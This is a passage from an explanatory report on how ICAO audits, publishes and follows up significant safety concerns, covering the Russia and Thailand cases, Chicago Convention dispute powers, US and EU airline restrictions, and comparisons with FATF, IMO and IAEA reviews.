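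ICAO can remove a significant safety concern without visiting the country again. The state reports what it has done, and the committee decides whether the evidence is good enough. If it is, ICAO takes the concern off its restricted platform and its public site, tells member states in a bulletin, and informs its review board for states in difficulty. It then recommends a validation mission to check the work on site.

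For ordinary findings about inspections, ICAO normally wants that visit, or a video session, before it changes the score. The quicker treatment of concerns makes sense because a state can remove an immediate danger, for example by switching off the untested beacons, without improving its regulator at all. The findings behind the concern would remain open, so the end of a warning is weak evidence of the general quality of a country's oversight.

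### Which states have one

From 2022 to 2024, ICAO identified eleven significant safety concerns, and states resolved five, including two identified before 2022. At the end of 2024, nine concerns were open in six countries. One dated from 2018 and the other eight were new. States had therefore resolved only three of the eleven new concerns, although some of the eleven were still recent.

The African cases show why a state may take years over something that sounds simple. As of October 2025, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Liberia had had open concerns since 2022, and Zimbabwe since 2023. All three countries lacked documented flight tests of beacons or documented checks that approach paths cleared the obstacles around them. ICAO's *Air Navigation Deficiencies & Significant Safety Concerns (SSCs)* (2025), a paper for a regional meeting in Gabon, blames several things for the delay:

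- Several regulators do not have enough inspectors who understand the design of flight procedures.
- Flight tests are expensive, and national budgets are small.
- Some air navigation providers have no access to a certified test aircraft and no contract with a company that has one.
- In some cases the agencies involved do not coordinate, or politicians give the work a low priority.

ICAO's regional offices and other regional organisations had helped to write the corrective plans, held a workshop and sent missions to win political support. The paper also suggests that the African branch of CANSO, an association of air navigation providers, could arrange regional access to test aircraft. This seems sensible, since a country with only a few beacons has little use for its own test aircraft.

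The list has changed since then. ATC News' *Zimbabwe successfully resolves its International Civil Aviation Organization Significant Safety Concerns (SSC)* (2026) reported in August 2026 that Zimbabwe had resolved its concern, about three years after ICAO raised it. ICAO raised one new concern in 2025, but its annual report does not name the state. The report mentions no resolved concerns for 2025, so there were probably ten at the end of that year. Apart from Zimbabwe, the states most recently on record with an open concern are Russia, in September 2025, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Liberia, in October 2025. Bhutan and Ecuador were on the list at the end of 2024. ICAO's public results page shows the current list and is updated as cases open and close.

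### How states came to accept publication

In the early years, ICAO kept its full audit reports confidential and published a shorter version only if the audited state agreed. For the audits of 1999 to 2004, 162 states consented. According to AeroSafety World (2008), the magazine of the Flight Safety Foundation, 75 of them released a full summary report and 87 an executive summary.

Pressure for more openness came partly from accident investigations. In June 2003 an MD-88 airliner ran off the end of a runway in the Netherlands after its crew abandoned the take-off too late. The Dutch authorities then recommended that ICAO look into how it could make audit results public.

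In March 2006 the heads of the world's civil aviation authorities agreed that the public should have access to appropriate information from the audits. They hoped publicity would push governments to comply faster, and they believed citizens had a legitimate interest in air safety. They also asked for a quick way to deal with the most serious problems, and the ICAO Council approved the procedure for significant safety concerns that year.

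A compromise over how much to publish required every state to release either its final report or a one-page chart, and let the state choose which. The reports that states had published by July 2008 averaged 152 pages and showed which findings the state accepted and which it disputed. The chart only rated each of the eight critical elements from 1 to 10.

By that date, results from the new round of audits were online for 28 states. Half had released their reports and half only the chart. Another 47 states had chosen to release the chart once their results were ready. Indonesia, Jordan, Sudan and Trinidad and Tobago had published nothing from their first audits but now published the full report. Australia, France, Sweden and the United Kingdom had released full summaries the first time but now chose the chart. So did the Netherlands, which had originally asked ICAO to look into publication.

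Significant safety concerns took longer to reach the public. A 2010 safety conference asked ICAO to work out how to share them with the industry and to study how to give passengers usable information about them. In 2012 the Council adopted a standard text for the public notices. In 2025 the Executive Committee drafted a new resolution on the audits, which the Assembly adopted as A42-12. The draft in ICAO's report of the committee directs the Secretary General to keep sharing the concerns with the public so that people can make "an informed decision" about the safety of air transport.

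ICAO now gives the public little information for that purpose. Its results page shows a country's scores by area and whether it has a significant safety concern, with the standard note. The detailed findings go to member states. In 2008, the public could download Indonesia's 272-page report, which contained far more about its regulator than the page now shows about any country.

### The case for keeping security concerns secret

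The most serious finding in ICAO's confidential security audits is a significant security concern, which ICAO posts on a secure portal open only to member states. At the end of 2024, there were 24 open security concerns in 11 states, compared with nine safety concerns in six states. ICAO raised eight more security concerns in 2025, and states resolved three, which would leave 29. ICAO publishes these totals in its reports but doesn't name the states.

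The main argument for secrecy is that attackers could use published findings. If ICAO announced that an airport was failing to screen cargo properly, somebody might send a bomb through it. Even a country's name on a list could help an attacker choose a target. Publishing weaknesses in safety oversight rarely creates this risk. Knowing that a navigation beacon is overdue for a flight test is of little use to an attacker, but it helps pilots.

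Secrecy keeps passengers from avoiding an airport with a problem, so they have to rely on their own governments to read the portal and demand extra checks. It also lets the state with the problem decide what the public hears, and governments have much more reason to announce the end of a security concern than the beginning of one. In June 2026 the government of the Democratic Republic of the Congo announced that ICAO had lifted a security concern about the country. Newsaero's *DRC Takes Step Towards Aviation Safety Overhaul as ICAO lifts security concern* (2026) correctly called it a security concern in the headline but a "Significant Safety Concern" in the text, so a reader could easily have taken it as news about the untested beacons.

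ICAO is probably right to keep security concerns from the public, because publishing a weakness could get people killed. A state can still feel some pressure when only other governments can see the concern. From 2022 to 2024, states dealt with 17 preliminary security concerns before ICAO posted them on the portal. Some may have been easy to fix, so the figure does not prove that the prospect of posting prompted states to act.

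### The objections to publishing safety concerns

The first argument for publishing safety concerns is that passengers and people under the flight path bear the risk. Other governments already know about the danger, so it is hard to justify hiding it from the people on board. Publicity can also help a regulator that has spent years asking its finance ministry for inspectors. ICAO found that lack of political priority was one of the causes of delay in Africa, and a public warning is hard for a minister to ignore.

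One objection is that publicity does not give a state the money it needs to fix the problem, for example by hiring a test aircraft. Liberia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo had been on the list for about three years by October 2025, despite the embarrassment and considerable help from ICAO. Publicity is therefore not enough for a state short of money and specialists. But this is a weak reason to withhold the warning from passengers, and publishing it may still have made help easier to get.

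A second worry is that states will hide problems from auditors who might publish them. Nervous officials might well be more frank if the findings stayed secret. But the state has to prove that it complies, so a regulator that conceals its flight-test records fails the audit question about them anyway.

Commercial harm, which already worried states in 1998, is a harder objection to answer. Thai airlines faced restrictions abroad after ICAO raised a concern about Thailand in 2015. The 90 days give the state time to act, and fear that its airlines will lose business may make it do so. But the loss can fall on a company that did not cause the problem. If an air navigation provider has not tested its beacons, the national airline may lose passengers to foreign airlines that use the same beacons.

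ICAO could make its notices more precise by adding a sentence to each one on what the concern involves, such as approach paths or a particular group of aircraft. It already sends the details to 193 governments, so the sentence would reveal little that is sensitive. The added detail would let passengers make the informed decision the Assembly wants them to make, and it would spare companies that have nothing to do with the problem.

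### Russia and the aircraft on two registers

Russia's listing is the hardest test of the system because the safety concern arose from a political conflict. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western sanctions required foreign leasing companies to end their contracts with Russian airlines. Russia kept many of the aircraft and added them to its own register while they were still registered abroad.

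The Chicago Convention does not allow an aircraft to have a valid registration in two states at once. The state of registration also issues the certificate of airworthiness and the radio licence, so if two states claim the same aircraft, it is unclear whose certificate counts and which regulator is responsible for the aircraft's condition. On 15 June 2022 ICAO notified its members of a significant safety concern about Russia. According to Russia's later description of the bulletin, the grounds were dual registration and the resulting doubt about whether the certificates and radio licences were valid. Russia had 90 days to resolve the concern. It told ICAO in August what it had done, but by 15 September the warning was on ICAO's public website.

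Russia put its complaint to the 2025 Assembly in a paper co-sponsored by the Interstate Aviation Committee, a regional body based in Moscow. The paper, *ICAO Policies and Procedures for Assigning the Significant Safety Concern Status (SSC)* (2025), says that ICAO listed Russia for political reasons, to put pressure on it.

The first objection, that ICAO raised the concern without visiting Russia, is accurate. Its last comprehensive audit there was in 2014 and 2015, and it did not ask to carry out another before the dispute. But ICAO's procedure allows it to raise a concern at any time on evidence from the state or other sources. A visit also seems unnecessary here, because officials can establish whether an aircraft is on two registers by reading the registers.

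Russia also points to its results. It scored 80.69 per cent overall in the old audit, which found no significant safety concerns. Its airworthiness score in 2022 was 77.4 per cent, above the 75 per cent that ICAO's global safety plan set as a target for 2024. From 2020 to 2024 it averaged 1.6 accidents per million departures of large aircraft, against 2.0 for ICAO's members as a whole. These figures are some evidence about Russian aviation in general, but they do not resolve the concern. The audit took place years before the dual registrations, and an average for the whole fleet may hide a problem with part of it. Serkan Simitcioglu, who helps to run ICAO's audit programme, told *USOAP Insight* that there was a "clear need" to explore time limits for old results, although ICAO had made no decision.

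Russia's complaint about the wording of the public notice is much stronger. The notice uses the standard text, which does not mention dual registration, so the warning appears to cover all of Russia's airworthiness oversight. According to Russia, thousands of its aircraft have only a Russian registration, and ICAO's Secretary General acknowledged this in a letter in September 2022. Readers cannot learn this from the public page. Russia, like Liberia or any other listed state, has an interest in a notice that specifies the problem.

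Finally, Russia says that the dual registration resulted directly from the sanctions. It cites a 2024 declaration by ministers of 18 states, including Russia itself and Zimbabwe, which had a concern of its own at the time. The sanctions probably did cause the problem, but the definition covers any state that allows a dangerous operation, even one that blames others for the circumstances. Russia could have ended the dual registration by returning the aircraft or agreeing on a transfer with the other state of registration, although both would have been costly or politically difficult.

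ICAO's case is weakest on whether the risk was immediate. Nobody had tested the beacons, whereas Russia's regulator was presumably still inspecting the aircraft it had registered. ICAO had to judge that an aircraft without a clearly valid certificate is an immediate danger to international flights. That judgement is reasonable, because mutual recognition depends on those certificates, but political sympathies could affect it. Russia's paper offers no direct evidence that they did. It mentions earlier information about the motives behind the decision but does not describe it.

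The Assembly did not adopt Russia's proposed resolution, which would have told the Council to keep politics out of how ICAO assigns and publishes concerns. The proposal would also have cancelled A41-2, a 2022 resolution on Russia's infractions of the Chicago Convention. The Executive Committee's report records only a short reply to the paper, noting that the committee had already agreed, under another agenda item, to recommend that A41-2 remain in force. The committee did not say whether the safety concern was biased, and its draft of the new audit resolution contains none of Russia's proposed changes.

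The debate on A41-2 was more heated. Many delegations described the Council's handling of the infractions by Russia, Belarus and North Korea as strictly technical and not political, while a small number objected that ICAO was politicising its technical work. One delegation appealed against the chair's summary, but a large majority upheld the summary by a show of hands. The delegations' remarks were not a ruling on the safety concern, which a separate ICAO committee had confirmed three years earlier.

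## Who imposes the penalties

A warning on ICAO's website does not ground a single aircraft. ICAO describes itself as no more an aviation regulator than INTERPOL is a police force, in a text reposted as Impactpool's *ICAO*. Yet Thai airlines lost routes after a bad audit in 2015. The phrase "without enforcement" is accurate only in a narrow sense, which is that the body doing the checking leaves the punishing to others. A bad audit can have consequences from four directions:

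- The audited state can act against its own operators. It can fine an airline, suspend its certificate or prosecute a pilot, and nobody else has this everyday power over them.
- Other states can restrict foreign operators that fly in. Each state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over its airspace under Article 1 of the Chicago Convention, as ICAO has pointed out in a statement on safety assessments.
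- Private parties can change their terms. An insurer can charge more, a leasing company can keep its aircraft out of the country, and a foreign airline can stop selling seats on a partner's flights.
- ICAO itself can report a state to the other members, decide a dispute against it or condemn it. In rare circumstances it can also set off a flight ban or the loss of a vote.

Private consequences are the hardest to trace, because insurance and leasing contracts are usually confidential. They are also hard to separate from government action. The companies that stopped leasing aircraft to Russian airlines in 2022, for example, had to do so under sanctions, regardless of any ICAO notice.

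### What the Chicago Convention lets ICAO do

ICAO's mildest power is to report its members' failures to comply. Under Article 54 of the Convention (United Nations Treaty Series, 1948), the Council must report to all states any infraction of the Convention and any failure to carry out the Council's recommendations or determinations. It must also report an infraction to the Assembly if the state responsible does not act within a reasonable time after being notified. Khalid Alshamsi and Attila Sipos treat this kind of publicity as a "quasi-sanctioning instrument" in *The Legal Concerns of the Settlement Disputes by the Council* (2024), and count the circulation of audit results as an example.

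Under Article 69 of the Convention, the Council can consult a state whose airports or navigation facilities, including radio services, are not reasonably adequate for international flights, and can recommend improvements. A state that ignores those recommendations has not infringed the Convention. The drafters of 1944 presumably did not want to oblige poor countries to buy equipment. The Convention is therefore more lenient about untested beacons than ICAO's audits are about a regulator that leaves them switched on.

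The stronger powers are in the chapter on disputes, Articles 84 to 88, and they work in stages:

1. Two or more states disagree about the interpretation or application of the Convention or its Annexes, and negotiation fails.
2. One of them applies to the Council, which decides the case. Council members that are parties to the dispute cannot vote.
3. The losing side can appeal to an arbitral tribunal or to the world court, now the International Court of Justice. An appeal normally suspends the decision. The exception is a decision on whether an international airline is complying with the Convention, which stays in force during the appeal unless the Council says otherwise.
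4. If the Council finds that an airline is not conforming to a final decision, every member state must keep that airline out of its airspace.
5. If a state is in default under the chapter, the Assembly suspends its vote in the Assembly and the Council.

A worldwide flight ban would be a severe sanction, but ICAO would only decide on it, and the member states would have to enforce it by closing their airspace. The loss of a vote is milder, and ICAO plays it down further. When addressing whether states can sanction each other through ICAO, the organization writes that the Assembly "may" suspend a vote, although the treaty's wording is "shall".

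An audit result cannot trigger either penalty directly. Another state would first have to bring a dispute over the audited state's failings and win it. A state can also lose its vote under Article 62 for not paying its contributions to ICAO, and that penalty does not require a dispute first.

### Ten disputes in eighty years

States seldom bring disputes to the Council. Alshamsi and Sipos list only ten in nearly 80 years. Most were about access to airspace, and none arose from a poor audit. The earliest, between India and Pakistan in 1952, concerned a prohibited zone that Indian aircraft could not cross although Iranian airlines could. The Council noted in January 1953 that the two states had settled it.

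Alshamsi and Sipos blame the low number partly on the Council's make-up. Its 36 members, less than a fifth of the full membership, are governments, which tend to vote according to their political interests. A state that is not on the Council has to look for allies there. Alshamsi and Sipos would prefer a separate judicial body for aviation disputes. They also allow for a less gloomy explanation, that states settle most of their disputes through diplomacy or elsewhere.

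According to ICAO, the Council decided the merits of a dispute for the first time on 12 May 2025. It voted that Russia had breached the Convention's ban on using weapons against civil aircraft in flight when a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Australia and the Netherlands had brought the case in 2022. Because the penalties for airlines and states depend on an earlier decision, they are very unlikely to have been used before 2025.

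The two winning countries sought a modest remedy: they asked the Council to order Russia to negotiate with them over reparation (Government of the Netherlands, *ICAO Council*, 2025). The Council issued its final decision on 30 June, and in September Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice "on all grounds", including jurisdiction and the facts (AP, 2025). Russia relies partly on Article 89, which preserves the freedom of action of states at war. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) notes that Russia also disputes the standard of proof and the attribution of the attack. Under Article 86, the appeal suspends the Council's decision until the court rules.

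Russia has used the same procedure as a claimant, applying to the Council against 37 states that had closed their airspace to its aircraft or imposed aviation sanctions after the invasion of Ukraine. *Moscow's Diplomatic Moves in Montreal*, an article in the journal *Air and Space Law*, examines whether the Council would be able to decide such a case. A decision needs 19 votes, a majority of the Council's 36 members, and the parties cannot vote. If 18 of the 37 states sat on the Council, only 18 members could vote, and no decision would be possible even if they all agreed. The rule makes sense for a dispute between two neighbours but fails when one state is in dispute with a large part of the membership, as a state whose oversight had alarmed dozens of others might be.

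### Condemnation by the Assembly

The Assembly can act more quickly because it only has to pass a resolution. In autumn 2025 it addressed interference with satellite navigation, in which a ground transmitter drowns out the signals an aircraft uses to find its position, or replaces them with false ones. The Council had determined that recurring interference from North Korea and from Russian territory infringed the Convention. Asian Aviation's *ICAO Assembly News in Brief* (2025) reports that the Assembly endorsed this finding and condemned both states in two resolutions.

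The sequence follows Article 54: the Council finds an infraction, the state does not stop, and the matter goes to the Assembly. It also shows the method's weakness, because the Assembly responded with a more formal expression of concern, deploring that the interference had continued despite the Council's repeated expressions of concern. Asian Aviation mentions no penalty. A government that jams satellite signals for military reasons is unlikely to stop because of a resolution, although the finding may help other states justify their own measures.

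Members can also punish a state informally, through elections. Russia lost its seat on the Council in 2022, when it received 80 votes and needed 86, according to ch-aviation's *Russia loses ICAO governing council re-election bid*. The Convention does not define losing an election as a penalty, and each government could vote as it liked. But Russia lost its vote in the body that adopts standards and decides disputes. Article 88 suspends a state's voting power in both the Assembly and the Council, so the election had much the same effect as the Council half of that suspension, without a legal case.

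### The compliance guidance of October 2026

On 27 October 2026 ICAO announced new legal guidance to improve compliance. It covers how states enforce the rules of the air, such as those on altitudes and rights of way, against individual pilots and operators. It does not address states that fail their audits, although the headline suggests a tougher approach to them.

Article 12 of the Convention requires each state to make sure that aircraft over its territory, and its own aircraft anywhere, obey the flight rules in force there. Each state also undertakes to ensure that violators are prosecuted. This is harder once the violator goes home. Suppose a pilot licensed in country A ignores an air traffic instruction over country B and then lands back in A. B has the radar record, but the licence is under A's control, and the pilot may go unpunished unless an official in B knows whom to call in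 A.

ICAO found that enforcement of Article 12 was "inconsistent" and that coordination was often lacking, according to *ICAO proposes solutions to improve enforcement of the 'Rules of the Air'* from CAPA, an aviation news and research company. ICAO's Legal Committee proposed the first guidance document on implementing the article and an online platform where states could notify each other of possible violations and find the responsible official. It also wanted states to be able to choose between criminal prosecution, administrative penalties, civil actions and educational measures. It suggested existing regional arrangements as models for wider cooperation.

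The idea goes back to a proposal by Brazil and the United States, in ICAO's *Article 12 of the Chicago Convention*, that aviation authorities promptly notify each other of alleged violations. Both countries had reason to consider the subject after a business jet with American pilots collided with a Brazilian airliner over the Amazon in 2006, killing all 154 people on the airliner. In 2016 Brazil also brought a dispute before the ICAO Council over how the United States had applied Article 12. An ICAO task force then surveyed how states implement the article and began work on the web tool, as ICAO reported to the 2025 Assembly.

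None of this gives ICAO a new sanction. The committee stressed that the tools are "facilitative and non-binding", and the Council still has to consider them, according to ATC News' *ICAO prepares international legal framework for transformative changes in civil aviation* (2026). They should still be useful, because much of the enforcement gap in cross-border cases is probably administrative, and a list of working telephone numbers costs less than a tribunal. The choice of educational measures carries some risk, since a state that wanted to protect its own airline could close the case by sending the pilot on a short course.

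### American ratings and European bans

The penalties airlines fear most come from the governments of large markets. The United States and the European Union each keep a public list, and travellers often confuse these lists with each other and with ICAO's.

The American scheme, the International Aviation Safety Assessment programme, began in 1992, two years after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York. The FAA assesses the regulators of countries whose airlines fly to the United States or want to. It puts a country in Category 1 if its oversight meets ICAO standards and in Category 2 if it does not. The FAA does not assess individual airlines, so an excellent airline and a careless one from the same country get the same rating.

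The European scheme rests on Regulation 2111/2005, which the EU adopted after several fatal crashes of charter and foreign airlines. The European Commission decides which airlines to ban, after consulting experts from the member states and taking technical advice from EASA. It can ban a single airline because of its own record, or every airline that a state has certified if it concludes that the state's regulator is unable or unwilling to supervise them.

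| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| What the list names | Countries | Airlines, sometimes all those of one country |
| Legal basis | Foreign airlines need an economic permit from the Department of Transportation and operating terms from the FAA | Regulation 2111/2005, binding in all member states |
| Procedure | FAA experts visit the regulator and discuss any shortcomings with the government before the FAA settles the rating | The airline sees the essential facts, has ten working days to comment and can ask for a hearing |
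| What a bad result forbids | New routes and other expansion; US airlines may not sell seats under their own flight codes on the country's airlines | Flights to, from and within the EU; for some airlines, only flights with certain aircraft |
| What remains possible | Existing flights, under closer FAA inspection; new ones with aircraft and crews hired from an airline in a Category 1 country | Flights with aircraft and crews hired from an airline that is not banned |
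| Use of ICAO's findings | They can help the FAA decide whom to assess, but it makes its own assessment | The regulation names ICAO's audits among the evidence on a regulator's ability to enforce standards |

The American sanction is lighter for airlines that already fly to the United States than for those that do not. While Mexico was in Category 2, from May 2021 to September 2023, its airlines kept their many flights to the United States but could not add routes, and Delta had to take its code off flights operated by its Mexican partner, Aeromexico. An airline with no American flights cannot start any under the same rating. Kazakhstan is in this position and is trying to gain access. The FAA finished a five-day assessment there in autumn 2026, a step towards Category 1 and flights by Air Astana, as Comoglio reported in *FAA Completes Safety Audit Of Kazakhstan Aviation System* (2026).

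The European Commission's June 2025 update left 169 airlines banned from the EU. Of these, 142 came from 17 countries whose regulators the Commission distrusted, 22 were Russian, and five were banned for their own failings. Suriname and Tanzania were the newest of the 17. The Commission usually revises the list once or twice a year, so the current version may differ.

This list is only loosely connected to ICAO's. At the end of 2024, six countries had an open significant safety concern. Six months later, the EU had banned all airlines from two of them, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Liberia, as well as 22 airlines from Russia and one from Zimbabwe. It had banned none from Bhutan or Ecuador. It also kept out all airlines from Nepal, even though Nepal had resolved its safety concern with ICAO in 2017.

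Most of these differences have reasonable explanations. ICAO asks whether a danger is immediate, while the Commission asks whether it can trust an airline's certificate. A concern about untested beacons is a weak reason to ban an airline from Europe, where it would use European beacons. The American scheme avoids this problem by covering only personnel licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness, the subjects ICAO's audits first covered. But most of the open concerns Singh counted were about air navigation, which the American ratings do not cover.

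### Thailand, 2015 to 2025

Thailand is the best-known case in which an ICAO audit led to penalties, and almost all of them came from somewhere other than ICAO.

| Date | What happened | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Auditors find serious problems in how Thailand certifies its airlines | ICAO |
| March 2015 | Japan and South Korea stop Thai airlines from adding flights | Other states |
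| June 2015 | The significant safety concern appears on the public website | ICAO |
| October 2015 | A new regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand, starts work | Thailand |
| December 2015 | The FAA lowers Thailand to Category 2; the EU decides not to ban any Thai airline | Other states |
| September 2017 | Airlines without a new certificate have to stop international flights | Thailand |
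| October 2017 | ICAO removes the concern | ICAO |
| April 2025 | The FAA returns Thailand to Category 1 | Other states |

Japan and South Korea imposed restrictions almost three months before the public listing. Governments receive ICAO's notices before the public does, and these two acted without needing public pressure. The restrictions applied to charter flights, new routes and changes of aircraft, while regular services continued. The public listing therefore cannot have caused the earliest penalties, although it may have made them harder for governments to lift.

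Thailand's old regulator, the Department of Civil Aviation, also ran many of the country's regional airports, so it had to supervise itself. The government split it up. The new authority hired foreign advisers, rewrote its procedures and began recertifying the airlines, reviewing their manuals and having them demonstrate how they operated. About a dozen airlines that had not finished by the deadline of 1 September 2017 had to stop flying abroad. Thailand, the audited state, thus imposed the harshest penalty in the affair, stricter than Japan's or South Korea's measures because it ended existing flights.

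The airlines' losses are hard to estimate because so much of what they lost was business they had not yet started. NokScoot, a budget airline that began flying from Bangkok in 2015 and wanted to serve Japan and South Korea, did not open its Tokyo route until 2018. The American downgrade had less immediate effect because no Thai airline was flying to the United States at the time. Thai Airways had ended its Los Angeles flights a few weeks earlier for commercial reasons. But the downgrade prevented Thai airlines from returning with their own aircraft.

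The most puzzling part is that the FAA took seven and a half years longer than ICAO, which was satisfied in October 2017. ICAO had confirmed that one immediate danger was gone, while the FAA wanted evidence that the whole system for licensing, operations and airworthiness met the standards. The pandemic probably added to the delay, as did the lack of any Thai airline in a hurry to fly to America. Even so, Thai airlines could reasonably have questioned the value of ICAO's clearance.

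The European Commission, by contrast, had the same ICAO findings and chose to keep monitoring Thai airlines without banning them. That audit led to a freeze in Japan and South Korea and a downgrade in the United States. Leaving penalties to states means accepting such inconsistency, but it also means that one government's mistake does not automatically shut an airline out of every market.

### Are the importing states the real enforcers?

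Critics can argue that ICAO's audits disguise the power of a few rich markets. If Japan, the United States and the EU did not act on a finding, it would have little effect on an airline. These governments also choose whom to punish and for how long, as they did with Thailand and Nepal. A regulator in a small country has good reason to care more about the FAA's next visit than about ICAO's.

This is largely right about who imposes the penalties, but the threat works only on countries whose airlines fly to a rich market or hope to. Liberia has few flights of its own to lose, so being shut out of Europe gives its government little extra reason to pay for beacon tests. Most countries would also hurt themselves more than the United States if they restricted American airlines over weaknesses in the FAA. The FAA, the regulator on which the most passengers depend, is therefore among the least exposed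 to this kind of penalty.

Without ICAO, importing states could still turn away foreign aircraft, and they would probably behave worse. A government needs some basis for refusing aircraft, and ICAO's audits provide evidence gathered using the same questions in every country. The accused state can also cite that evidence in its defence. Before the mandatory audits, a country that failed an American assessment had no comparable international result to cite. The audits also help governments that could never send inspectors around the world. A small island state can read the same findings as Japan when deciding whether to accept a charter airline.

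Importing states may also be suspected of using safety to protect their own airlines from competition. The temptation is real, but the American sanction also hurts American companies, as it did when Delta lost the use of its code on Aeromexico's flights. A better safeguard is the EU's duty to give an airline the facts and hear its reply. Other governments that restrict flights because of an ICAO notice would do well to copy this.

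### Should airlines pay for their regulators' failings?

An airline cannot hire inspectors for its government or rewrite its country's aviation law, yet it can be penalized when its government fails to do so. In most areas of law this would look unfair. A Category 2 rating prevents the airline from expanding service to the United States, and a European ban on all of a country's airlines can exclude it without any finding about its own aircraft. In Thailand, airlines with good safety records had to wait alongside those that had obtained their certificates too easily.

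The usual answer is that these measures are precautions, which can be justified even when nobody is at fault. An airline whose regulator did not check it properly may be safe, but the certificate that other states rely on under Article 33 no longer shows that it is. Passengers should not have to accept that uncertainty so that the airline can keep its schedule.

This is convincing for failings in licensing and airworthiness. It also suggests a remedy, letting a good airline prove its safety in some other way, as the EU does. The EU banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007, released Garuda, the national carrier, and a few others in 2009, and lifted the last bans in 2018. In June 2025 it still banned all but two of Angola's airlines. The American system does not exempt individual airlines, so Aeromexico could not have escaped the freeze by showing that its own maintenance was excellent.

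Individual exemptions require European experts to examine the airline themselves, which is the duplication that Article 33 was supposed to avoid. A large carrier can afford to prepare for this more easily than a small one. Exemptions may also reduce the pressure for reform. A national airline that has lost its routes will lobby ministers to repair the regulator, and a government that ignored its inspectors for years may listen to its biggest airline. Once that airline is exempt, the ones still banned are small companies with little influence. Garuda was released nine years before the Indonesian ban ended, though nobody can say how much sooner the other airlines would have been released if Garuda had stayed banned.

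The argument from precaution is much weaker when the failing is unrelated to the airline's certificate, as with untested beacons. A foreign government can better protect its citizens from untested beacons by telling its own airlines not to use approaches that rely on them. It can do this under its own law without punishing anyone else.

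## How money laundering, shipping and nuclear safety bodies vary the design

International bodies outside aviation check governments differently. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body in Paris, evaluates how countries fight money laundering and terrorist financing. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency in London, audits how countries regulate ships. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna reviews nuclear regulators that invite it. It also hosts meetings at which states question one another about the safety of their nuclear power plants.

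None of these reviews ends with the international body fining a bank, detaining a ship or shutting down a reactor. Otherwise, they have less in common than one might expect.

| | Can a state refuse? | Laws or results? | What the public sees | Who acts on it | Who penalises operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation: ICAO audits | Members have promised to take part, but each visit needs consent | Laws, procedures and records of oversight | Scores by area, and the most serious safety concerns | The audited state, and other states that restrict flights | National regulators; other states can keep foreign airlines out |
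| Money laundering: FATF evaluations | A state that stays outside the system can face a review anyway | Both, with separate ratings | The full report, plus a grey list and a black list | The listed state, other governments and foreign banks | National supervisors and courts |
| Shipping: IMO audits | No, by treaty since 2016, but each audit needs a signed agreement | Laws and administration | A chart of scores under the new rules; reports only if the state agrees | Mainly the audited state | The state where the ship is registered; port states detain ships under a separate system |
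| Nuclear: IAEA reviews of regulators | Yes, although EU members must invite a review every ten years | Laws, and the regulator's organisation and practice | The report, unless the host objects | The host state | National regulators |
| Nuclear: peer review under the Convention on Nuclear Safety | Not if it has joined the convention | The state's own account of its laws, regulator and plants | A summary of each meeting, and many national reports | The reporting state | National regulators |

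### Separate ratings for laws and results

ICAO's headline score combines laws with practice, so a country with excellent manuals can still score 70 per cent even if its inspectors are inactive. FATF's *5th Round Revised Methodology* separates the two. Assessors judge technical compliance and effectiveness against different criteria and do not average the results.

Technical compliance is whether the country has the necessary laws and institutions. The assessors rate the country compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant on each of FATF's 40 Recommendations. Effectiveness is whether the system works. The assessors look at 11 outcomes, such as whether investigators pursue money launderers and whether the authorities can find out who really owns a company. They rate each outcome high, substantial, moderate or low.

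FATF calls its audits mutual evaluations because the assessors are mostly officials from other countries. They study the country's laws, visit it and write a report, which FATF's members discuss and adopt at their Plenary meeting. FATF evaluates its own members, and regional bodies use the same method to evaluate most of the other countries. The fifth round began in 2024 and follows a six-year cycle. According to FATF (2022), countries have three years after an evaluation to deal with the problems the assessors found.

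FATF schedules evaluations by risk, as ICAO does, but it gives most weight to the date of the last one and aims for a gap of no more than 11 years. It also considers the size of a country's economy and financial sector. Under a similar rule, ICAO's auditors would have returned to the United States well before 2024.

FATF's latest evaluation of the United States shows why it is useful to rate laws and results separately. FATF (2026) assessed the country as it stood during a visit in March 2026. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) reports that the United States received a low effectiveness rating for the transparency of company ownership and went into enhanced follow-up, a closer form of monitoring. Its effectiveness rating on this subject was also low in 2016. Between the two evaluations, Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required many companies to tell the Treasury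 who owned them, and in March 2024 FATF raised the country's legal rating from non-compliant to largely compliant. A year later the Treasury exempted American companies from the requirement.

The drawback is that effectiveness is much harder to judge than the existence of a law. Two teams could look at the same number of money laundering convictions in a country of ten million people and reasonably disagree about whether it is enough, and the country's reputation with foreign banks may depend on which team it gets. FATF therefore lets governments challenge a report even after the Plenary has adopted it. If at least two governments identify the same serious flaw, FATF examines it before publishing. It says it wants to keep poor assessments from damaging "the FATF brand". ICAO needs less of this review because its yes-or-no questions leave less to the auditor's judgement.

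### Onto the grey list and off it

A bad evaluation can lead to public listing. Under the procedures of FATF (2024), which FATF amended again in June 2026, a country goes to a special review group if it meets any one of these tests:

- It is only partially compliant or non-compliant on 15 or more of the 40 Recommendations.
- It has one of those two ratings on at least three of six core Recommendations, which cover basics such as making money laundering a crime and identifying bank customers.
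- It is low or moderate on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, and low on at least two of them.
- It is low on at least six outcomes.

A country with exemplary laws can therefore fail because of its results alone. Any government in the network can also nominate a country based on specific knowledge, for example that the country persistently refuses to help foreign investigators.

FATF then gives priority to active reviews of countries that are FATF members, have a high income, or have more than $10 billion in broad money, which is roughly cash plus bank deposits. The older criteria in FATF's *High risk and other monitored jurisdictions* were 20 weak legal ratings and $5 billion in financial assets, so FATF has become stricter about bad laws and more lenient towards small economies. FATF (2024) said in October that it wanted to relieve the pressure on the least developed countries and concentrate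 on greater risks to the financial system. This makes sense for money laundering, since a tiny banking sector can launder only a limited amount, but it would make less sense in aviation, where an untested beacon is as dangerous in Liberia as in Japan.

Once FATF has decided to review a country actively, the process has several steps:

1. The country normally gets a year to deal with the main problems, or two years if it is among the least developed. If it fixes all or nearly all of them, it never appears on the list.
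2. If it does not, a regional group of officials draws up an action plan with deadlines, in consultation with the country.
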